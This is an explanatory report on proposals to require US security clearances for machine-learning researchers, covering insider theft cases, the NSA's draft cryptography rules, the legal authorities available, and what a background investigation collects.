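# Security clearances for machine-learning researchers: due process, privacy and administrative burdens

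## What a clearance is, and why it is proposed for AI researchers

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, which officials have marked as harmful to national security if it gets out. In the United States, military personnel, diplomats, intelligence officers and many employees of defence contractors hold one. Most researchers don't hold one if they build machine-learning systems, which are software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. These researchers work for companies and universities, on projects the government has never classified.

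Since about 2024, some writers and officials have argued that AI researchers should need security clearances, at least if they work on the most capable systems. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping, was considering a clearance requirement for some AI research. The proposals differ widely in whom they would cover and what they are meant to protect. Most of the burden of a requirement, in lost privacy, mistaken exclusions, lost staff and paperwork, depends on those two choices.

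### How a clearance works

The government classifies information by the damage its release could do. Above the lowest level, Confidential, officials mark information Secret if they expect serious damage to national security and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work for one, must sponsor them and state that the job requires access. A clearance is not enough to see a particular document or project, because whoever controls it must also agree that the holder has a "need to know", meaning that their work requires it. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for a satellite programme has no right to read classified documents about submarines if the work doesn't require them.

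The process starts with a long questionnaire about the applicant's homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then conduct a background investigation, checking the answers against records and interviewing the applicant and others where the clearance level requires it. In adjudication, an official weighs the file against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money trouble and dishonesty, and grants or denies the clearance. People who receive one then come under continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert a reviewer to possible problems. The first three steps usually take months, and with narrow exceptions only US citizens are eligible.

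This system requires classified information and a sponsor, and most work at AI companies has neither. A government that wants cleared AI researchers must therefore either classify part of their work or use clearance-style vetting, which applies the same kind of inquiry to people whose work stays unclassified. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends something close to this for the most sensitive jobs, with companies adapting the government's adjudicative guidelines and adding a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. Someone denied a clearance can challenge the denial within the government, but a researcher whom a company rejects on the same grounds has only the protections of employment law.

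### Theft by insiders

Theft is the older of the two main reasons for extending clearances. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Chip designs and the engineering methods that make large training runs possible are also worth stealing. Vetting is a defence against theft by employees, who, unlike outsiders trying to break in over a network, already have a password and a reason to be in the building.

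The fullest public record concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports prosecutors' claim that he began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. By early 2023 he was also founding his own Chinese company, and he told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within a fortnight. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware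 and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The department does not list model weights among the trade secrets.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He saw no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it, according to the ruling excerpted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer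 sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The sentence also included a fine, which Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counted five entities.

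The other prominent case is more recent, and no court has yet ruled on the facts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays the Justice Department's account, in which OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September 2026. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Someone had installed it about two days earlier. Camera footage allegedly showed one of the company's engineers near the room, which he had no authority to enter, on several dates. Prosecutors say that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff opened an unattended bag that day and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder.

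The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He is a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he was on a product team. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials allege he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026) cites a CNBC report that he has pleaded not guilty.

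It is unclear whether a clearance investigation would have found anything that stopped either man. The earliest misconduct in evidence against Ding came three years after Google hired him, so an investigation in 2019 would probably have found little. The reporting duties of clearance holders might have helped more, since they cover foreign employment and many foreign contacts, and Ding had two undisclosed Chinese affiliations by early 2023. But he was hiding those from Google, and checks of criminal and financial records do not detect files being moved to a private cloud account. In the OpenAI case, the suspect allegedly entered a room he was already barred from, and staff found the recorder within about two days. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees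 can access. A clearance rule would still have kept both men out of cleared work, because neither was a US citizen.

Two cases are also too few to show how common such insiders are, and they leave out anyone who was never caught. The companies act as if the threat were serious. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting on their existing precautions. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it warned that people seek jobs there under false identities and that state-backed actors could pressure employees.

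Government would probably help most in detecting false identities. Federal investigators can compare an applicant's claimed history with records that no private employer can see, and they may know things about foreign intelligence services that no company does.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for security well beyond what companies have now. He is an unexpected advocate, as a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He argues that prosecutions such as Ding's come only after a spy is inside, which is too late for a technology that could settle the balance of power between states. He also thinks commercial companies can't be left to hold off a hostile intelligence service on their own, any more than the operator of a private nuclear site could. However, much of his evidence concerns weaknesses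 that vetting staff would not fix. He cites a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI on attacks that could paralyse a data centre for under $20,000, on Chinese-made components that might contain back doors, and on a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware draws.

### Dangerous knowledge and the price of computing

The second reason concerns knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Stealing model weights requires moving a large file past the company's defences, but an employee can memorise a mathematical result or the idea behind a cheaper training method and leave with it.

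The leading example in 2026 came from cryptography. VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and build on it.

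Models can also provide dangerous information on request. Before releasing a model, companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Just Security points out that such a test could release legally controlled information to whoever runs it. This is a reason to vet testers, even those who cannot copy the model.

The weight of this second reason depends partly on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. The United States has relied heavily on controlling hardware, above all by restricting exports of advanced chips, which officials can count because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. Suppose, for illustration, that training a certain dangerous system takes 100,000 chips and that a determined buyer can gather 5,000 unnoticed. Chip controls would then keep the buyer from training it. But if a better training method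 cut the requirement by a factor of twenty, the buyer would have enough. More generally, hardware controls stop working once the gain in efficiency reaches the ratio between the chips a project originally needed and the chips someone can get unnoticed. The scarce ingredient is then the method, which is held in documents and in people's heads, and clearances control who has access to that kind of information.

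However, if a modest cluster of chips is enough to train the system, people in other countries can also experiment and find the method for themselves, and vetting American employees does nothing to stop them. Two companies reached the cryptographic findings separately, which suggests that the secret has a limited life, although both had leading models, so this does not show how soon a weaker competitor would get there. Cheap computing strengthens the case for guarding knowledge but shortens the time it can be kept secret. A clearance requirement is therefore easiest to justify where a finding is hard to rediscover and would do great harm in the meantime.

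### The proposals and where they stand

The call for clearances reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and he argued that the leading companies' security could not keep out a determined state. He wanted the companies to isolate their data centres, use offices built to the standard for classified work, keep information in separate compartments, and require clearances, intensive vetting and constant monitoring for research staff. He doubted that private companies could manage this without the government. The plan is now mainly of historical interest, and official proposals since then have asked for less.

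Arnold's proposal of August 2025 would scale requirements to a model's risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and novel algorithms. Only work on high-risk models would require federal vetting and clearance for staff, continuing security training and government-audited data centres. Arnold would classify models by their capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning, whether they hold to their goals under adversarial conditions, and their potential for both civilian and military use. He leaves the exact thresholds to a task force, so the number of people who would need a clearance is undetermined.

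The first official text to mention vetting for AI companies is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into military and intelligence agencies faster. Section 4(c) gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the wider intelligence community 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint exercises, better physical and cyber security for data centres and, among other things, "assisting with personnel vetting".

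Under that wording, a company can decline and the agencies can offer something else. Section 4(c) does not mention clearances or require anyone to publish what the partnerships involve. Just Security describes one way the help could work, in which the government would keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the company a recommendation about access. This would spare companies some awkward disclosure duties under state law, but a researcher could lose a job based on a file that neither the researcher nor the employer had read.

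The NSA's draft rules go much further. Reuters described them on 6 December 2026, citing two anonymous sources, in a story that Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The ideas being considered include US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, giving the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and limits on how commercial users can use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency has shared its draft with AI companies.

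According to the same sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. One Reuters source places Anthropic's pause in October, but *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives that month for OpenAI's. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company that received the request complied.

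Reuters could not determine whether the NSA means its proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. These gaps matter because a published regulation would give affected researchers a text to read and perhaps something to challenge in court, while an understanding between the NSA and three companies would not. The informal route is quite plausible. VandeHei reports that the NSA already scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. As of 7 December the draft had not been finalised, and Oreskovic was still asking who would enforce it.

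On a podcast broadcast the day of the Reuters story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But he called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, which does little to support clearing AI researchers in general. The remarks Reuters quoted do not mention clearances.

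Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. This is hard to dispute in the long run, but it is a weaker argument against a delay of some months, which could be valuable while banks, browsers and websites move to stronger encryption. Google and Mozilla have both sped up their own transitions.

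But delay is risky too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working throughout, the delay would erase about two-thirds of that lead, at least in this one field. A clearance requirement therefore looks like a way to end the pause, because it would let a smaller, vetted group resume the work. It would also require companies to seek exemptions for their foreign cryptographers or do without them.

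Reuters noted that private-sector employees often need a clearance for sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. If the NSA's idea became a rule, it would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

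### How many people a requirement would cover

No register of machine-learning researchers exists, and the size of the workforce depends on who counts as a researcher. Three rough measures give an idea of the range.

Company headcounts give the most direct estimate. According to press reports in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had around 10,000 employees in total. Not all are in the United States, and many work in sales, law or administration. If half do technical work, that is about 5,000 people. The companies have grown since, and the figure leaves out Meta, xAI and others, so it is more likely too low than too high.

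A count based on conference papers also includes university researchers. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, accepted roughly 5,300 papers to its main track in 2025. Assuming 5.5 authors per paper and 1.3 papers per author, about 22,000 people wrote them. If 40 per cent of those people work in the United States, that is around 9,000 researchers from one conference. Many others publish elsewhere, and companies never publish much of their most sensitive work.

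Labour statistics give larger numbers, but their categories match machine-learning researchers less closely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 40,000 computer and information research scientists in 2024. That category covers many fields besides machine learning and leaves out engineers who build AI systems but have the title of software developer. There were also well over 200,000 data scientists, some of whom train models.

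A rule for "AI researchers" could cover fewer than ten thousand people or more than a hundred thousand, depending on the definition. The table shows three illustrative populations. Their sizes are assumptions chosen to cover the range of proposals, and nobody has counted the people in them.

| Case | Assumed size | Who is in it | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | People who do AI-backed cryptography or can move raw model weights at the leading companies | The NSA's draft rules, if they apply only to a few companies |
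| Laboratory | 5,000 | Research and engineering staff at the leading companies | Aschenbrenner's locked-down laboratories; Arnold's top tier |
| Broad | 30,000 | Machine-learning researchers across companies and universities | No official proposal; the dangerous-knowledge argument applied to everyone who might make a discovery |

The narrow case covers about 100 people at each of five companies. The real number could be smaller if the NSA confined its rules to cryptographers, or much larger if it extended them to universities. The broad case goes beyond anything that Aschenbrenner, Arnold or the NSA is known to have proposed. The comparison includes it because, if a small group with cheap hardware can make a dangerous discovery, a rule that covers only five companies will miss many of the people who might make it. Memorandum 11 has no fixed place in the table, since a willing company could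 ask the government to help vet fifty people or its entire staff.

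## What law could require a clearance for private research

Outside nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, American law does not generally require a clearance for privately funded research. Without a new law from Congress or the companies' agreement, a clearance requirement for machine-learning researchers would have to be attached to something the government already controls, such as a contract, a classified document or a patent application.

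| Route | Whom it reaches | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Staff whom a company or university assigns to the contract | An employer that wants the work |
| Classification by executive order | People who handle information the government owns, produces or controls | A government link to the information |
| Patent secrecy order | Inventors who apply for a patent | A defence agency's opinion that publication would harm national security |
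| New statute | Whomever Congress names | A majority in Congress and an answer to free-speech challenges |
| Voluntary agreement | Staff of the companies that agree | The companies' consent |

Export controls can also limit what foreign staff see, but they do not require anyone to hold a clearance.

### Contracts and classified information

A company that wants classified contracts must obtain a facility clearance, a finding that the business can protect secrets. Its senior managers need personal clearances, and it has to disclose any foreign ownership. It can then sponsor employees for clearances. If a laboratory with 5,000 technical staff put 50 of them on a classified contract, it would need clearances only for those 50 and a few managers and security officers.

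An agency could also make clearance-style vetting a condition of contracts for unclassified work. For example, it could refuse to buy a model unless the company vetted everyone able to copy or alter the weights. But a company that doesn't need the sale can decline those terms.

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office administers, sets the general rules for classification. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have classifying authority. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. The official must also be able to describe damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

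Much AI research falls within the order's list of classifiable subjects, which includes cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security. The order prohibits classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security", but mathematics that breaks encryption is clearly related to it.

Ownership is a much bigger obstacle. If Anthropic's staff prove a theorem on the company's computers with the company's money, the government neither owns the proof nor commissioned it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the work drew on classified information that the developer had already seen. Obama's order has no such sentence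 and does not define "control", which leaves government lawyers some room to argue.

Cooperation with the government could bring private work under the order. If NSA mathematicians extend a company's result, their analysis is government information and officials can classify it. A joint project might also give the government control of the company's own notes. One source in the Reuters story that Geo News republished said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their work if officials classified it. They would struggle to object, because the order lets only authorised holders of information challenge its classification.

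Under the order's definition, a person has a "need to know" only if officials find that they need the information for an authorised governmental function. Developing a company's next model is not such a function, so an agency that wanted cleared researchers to continue their work at a company would probably have to make the project partly its own.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors who have never worked for it. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure in *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Patent Office shows potentially sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an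 order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Those who break the order can lose the invention's patent rights and face a fine or up to two years in prison.

Inventors get little warning because the list of subjects that prompt a review is classified, as Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The last version the public can read, from 1971, included inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators. Compensation has also been rare. The House Committee on Government Operations counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders, and the department had denied ten of them.

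The NSA has used the Act against academic cryptography. In 1978 it obtained an order covering an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order within two months after the university protested. Such cases are now unusual. Figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 674 new orders in the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, of which 76, about 11 per cent, applied to private inventors. The NSA sponsored only two of the 674.

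The Act would not cover most machine-learning research because it applies to an invention only when someone files a patent application, and AI companies can keep a training method as a trade secret instead. An order under the Act also mainly bans disclosure, and most orders do not subject the inventor to a background investigation.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The closest precedent for a clearance rule covering private knowledge is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, these are the only US statutes to have set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. They created a category called Restricted Data. DOE's *Restricted Data* now defines this as information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and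 the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified.

Unlike other secrets, Restricted Data does not have to be classified by an official or owned by the government. Information that fits the definition is "born classified" the moment someone thinks of it. On this reading, a physicist without a clearance who worked out a new warhead design alone at home would have created information he was not authorized to know. Access requires a clearance, which the Energy Department grants in two grades, Q for the most sensitive material and L for less sensitive material. The law directs investigators to look into a person's character, associations and loyalty.

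The most famous person to lose such a clearance was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, suspended his clearance in December 1953. The charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The hearing lasted nearly four weeks in spring 1954. The three members of the hearing board had studied FBI files that his lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened in on his conversations with those lawyers.

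The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but it voted two to one against him. A day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the result four to one, citing his associations and defects in his character. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. The case shows how much a clearance can depend on judgments of character, and how officials' policy disputes can affect those judgments. Oppenheimer could still run his institute in Princeton and do unclassified physics, but a machine-learning researcher denied a clearance under a broad rule might have no unclassified work left in the field.

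### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The analogy holds best for the reason behind the Act, which is that some knowledge is dangerous whoever produces it, and a rule that covers only government information will miss what companies and professors discover. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare advanced chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and they consider classifying AI research sound policy in principle.

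The Act also applies directly to a small part of AI work. CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to defining which research is restricted. The first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic nuclear science free and controlled only related technical information. Quist recounts that Congress found the line too hard to draw and restricted both. The line would be much harder to draw in machine learning, where the same training method can improve a translation program and a code-breaking system. Article VIII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a technical secretariat change the definition of restricted research as conditions change. This would make the definition easier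 to update, but researchers would find it harder to know what they may work on next year.

Much of the protection against the spread of nuclear weapons also came from physical barriers. Someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and fairly easy to guard. As Mark and Scher acknowledge, the barriers to AI development are lower, so protection would depend more on secrecy, which would have to cover far more people. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, the government already ran nearly the whole nuclear programme. Machine learning, by contrast, is an open, international field whose methods researchers have published for decades.

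### What a new statute would face

Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify private AI research. They think an agency would need a new law because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. The law could require clearances for cryptographers, staff with access to weights or everyone who trains large models. Requiring them for a whole occupation would raise its own constitutional problems.

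A ban on publishing would be the hardest part to defend. Courts call an order that stops speech in advance a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under a test from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. One judge found in 1979 that the government had met that test, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make privately developed information secret from the moment it is created.

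In 2025 Mark and Scher thought the government lacked the hard evidence of harm that it had for nuclear weapons. The cryptographic findings of 2026 strengthen its case in cryptography, since officials could show a judge a particular result and the encryption it weakens. But OpenAI and Anthropic have said the findings pose no immediate threat, which would make it difficult for the government to show that the harm is immediate.

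A law about access to model weights would probably be safer from a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but not weights. Congress could therefore require clearances for people who can copy the weights of listed models, and anyone could still publish ideas. Such a law would address theft of weights but would do little to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading.

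The usual procedure for making regulations is also slow for such a fast-moving field. Mark and Scher put White House review of a draft at up to 90 days, public comment at 30 to 60 days, and review of the final version at up to 90 more. The total can reach 240 days, or 360 if a complicated rule gets a 180-day comment period, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule. Congress can waive these steps, and an agency can sometimes skip public comment for good cause, but the people affected would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

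### Agreement without a law

Companies could also require clearances or similar vetting at the government's request, without a vote in Congress. They would write the condition into employment contracts and reassign or dismiss staff who refused. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already offers willing companies help with personnel vetting.

It is hard to tell how voluntary such arrangements are. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked for the pause in cryptography research. A company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a vetting request. But an agreement covers only the staff of companies that join, so a researcher who dislikes the terms can take the same ideas to a start-up or a university.

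Voluntary secrecy has worked before, at least for a while. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission, but failed, partly because of difficulties with the leading French group. By June 1940, as Quist describes, American scientists had set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a limited circle and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so authors kept credit for their discoveries. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists dismissed graphite after making faulty measurements, and never got enough heavy water to use instead.

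This is good evidence that a voluntary delay can be valuable even without clearances. However, the physicists were a small group with a common enemy and no products to sell. AI companies compete with each other, and Chinese laboratories have no reason to join a voluntary delay.

### What a cleared researcher signs

Executive Order 13526 requires anyone given access to classified information to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The standard agreement binds the signer for life unless the government grants a written release, and it gives the government any money earned from a forbidden disclosure. Many people who work with intelligence secrets must also submit later writing for prepublication review, in which officials check it for classified material before anyone else reads it. Company staff on a classified contract usually need approval to publish even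 unclassified information about the contract.

*Snepp v. United States* (1980) shows how strictly courts can enforce these promises. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, the Supreme Court let it take all his earnings from the book because he had broken his agreement and the trust that went with his job.

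Five former national-security employees challenged the modern review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that it had vague standards, set no firm deadlines and allowed officials to favour friendly authors. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2021, relying on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

A researcher who signs a nondisclosure agreement gives up much of the protection that newspapers had in the Pentagon Papers case. The government only has to show that the restriction is reasonable, which is far easier than showing that publication would cause immediate and irreparable damage. The restriction can also outlast the value of the secret. Classification normally lasts ten years if officials can't set an earlier date, and it can last 25. If an American researcher proved a theorem and a foreign laboratory published it six months later, the American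 would still have to wait for an official to declassify it before discussing it freely.

### A professor's research group

A hypothetical university professor trains models to look for weaknesses in encryption. The professor's research group has a federal grant and six doctoral students, three of them non-citizens. One of the group's papers is online and two are under review.

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985 to keep fundamental research as open as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If federally funded university research of this kind needs protection, the funding agency is supposed to classify it. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute allows it. Requiring everyone in an unclassified university laboratory to undergo vetting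 would therefore conflict with the directive, although a later president could revoke it.

Suppose the group finds a much faster attack on a widely used cipher. If the professor believes the finding needs classification, Executive Order 13526 requires grant-holders to protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The agency's authority to classify it could be disputed, because universities usually own what they discover with federal grants. The agency would have to show that the group produced the finding for the government, or that the grant gives the government control of it. If a private foundation had paid for all the research, the order would probably not apply.

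If the agency classifies the finding, the professor and the students need clearances to continue. The three citizens can apply, but if the process takes six months, a student with two years left loses a quarter of that time. The three non-citizens will almost certainly have to find other topics, even if one of them discovered the attack. The professor must withdraw the two papers under review, although the referees have already read them. Nobody can recall every copy of the paper online. The students cannot include classified results in a thesis that the university makes public.

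The group may also have to leave campus, because many universities do not allow classified research there. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, does such work at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site with its own security. A university without such a site would have to set up secure rooms and computers or let another institution take over the research.

The professor could refuse a clearance and use private money to work on a neighbouring topic. The finding would stay classified, but the professor would avoid a lifelong agreement and a possible requirement to submit later papers for official review. Accepting would give the professor access to the government's own work on the problem. The best-known researchers have the most other topics and funders to choose from, so they might be the hardest for the government to recruit.

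## What the background investigation collects

Suppose a company in San Francisco wants to put one of its engineers on a classified cryptography project that requires a Top Secret clearance. She is a 31-year-old US citizen who trains language models. She earned her doctorate in Toronto and still owns shares in a start-up she helped found there, as well as shares in her employer. She sees a therapist for anxiety and last used cannabis, which California law allows, four months ago. None of this automatically bars her from a clearance, but investigators will ask about most of it.

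### The questionnaire

She will probably fill in Standard Form 86, because its replacement is being phased in slowly. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, designed the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire to replace Form 86 and the shorter forms for less sensitive jobs. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), DCSA began using the questionnaire in April 2026 for updates from people it had already vetted, and collected just over 300 questionnaires that quarter. The council, which oversees vetting reform, plans to use it for all vetting by September 2027.

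Many questions on Form 86 cover the past seven years, some cover the past ten, and others have no time limit (ClearanceJobs, *What type of information is requested on a security clearance application (SF-86)*). The reasons in the table come mainly from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive better known as SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent.

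| Subject | What applicants report on Form 86 | The government's reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, schools and jobs | Ten years | To confirm the applicant's history and find people who know them |
| Relatives | Close family and in-laws, with their citizenship; no time limit | A foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through them |
| Foreign ties | Seven years of close contacts, trips and conferences abroad; no limit for foreign investments and property | Divided loyalty, manipulation or coercion |
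| Money | Seven years for most debts, bankruptcies and unpaid taxes | Debt can tempt people to break the law, and unexplained wealth may come from spying |
| Drugs | Seven years; no limit for use while holding a clearance | Impaired judgement and unwillingness to obey the law |
| Mental health | No limit for hospital stays, some court orders and certain serious diagnoses | Some conditions can impair judgement or reliability |
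| Police record | Seven years for most arrests and charges; no limit for serious offences | Doubt about whether the applicant follows rules |
| Computer misuse | Seven years | Doubt about whether the applicant would protect sensitive systems |
| Associations | No limit for links to terrorism or attempts to overthrow the government | Doubt about allegiance to the United States |

The foreign sections will probably take the engineer longest. She has to list her trips to conferences in Vancouver and Vienna, her close friends from Toronto who are not US citizens, and her stake in the start-up. OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016) estimates that the whole form takes 150 minutes, including finding records. Even if that optimistic estimate is right, 5,000 laboratory staff would spend 12,500 hours on it.

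The new questionnaire is narrower in several places. A non-profit organisation had complained that people were reporting trivial foreign contacts, and officials replied in OPM's *Notice of Submission for a New Information Collection Common Form* (2023) that clearer instructions would help reduce this. Applicants now report foreigners to whom they have ties of affection or obligation, or who know something about them that could be used as leverage. A co-author whom the engineer met twice would probably not count, but a close friend would. The period covered by many mental-health questions falls to five years, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024), and ClearanceJobs gives the same period for overdue debts. The questionnaire also adds questions about past breaches of rules on protected information, which ClearanceJobs' *Move Over SF 86 New Security Clearance Questionnaire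 Headed to Town* (2022) describes as a good guide to reliability.

The new form has a separate section on marijuana. A public comment endorsed by OPM described it as covering only the last 90 days, compared with seven years on Form 86. However, Federal News Network reports that more detailed questions about earlier use follow. John Berry, a lawyer who handles clearance cases, told the outlet that intelligence agencies would probably still ask about the whole history of use.

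### Releases, records and interviews

The engineer also signs releases that let investigators collect information about her from employers, schools, landlords, police, credit bureaus and others. A separate medical release lets them ask a clinician whether she has a condition that could affect her judgement or reliability. Investigators do not get unrestricted access to her medical records, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the RAND research institute.

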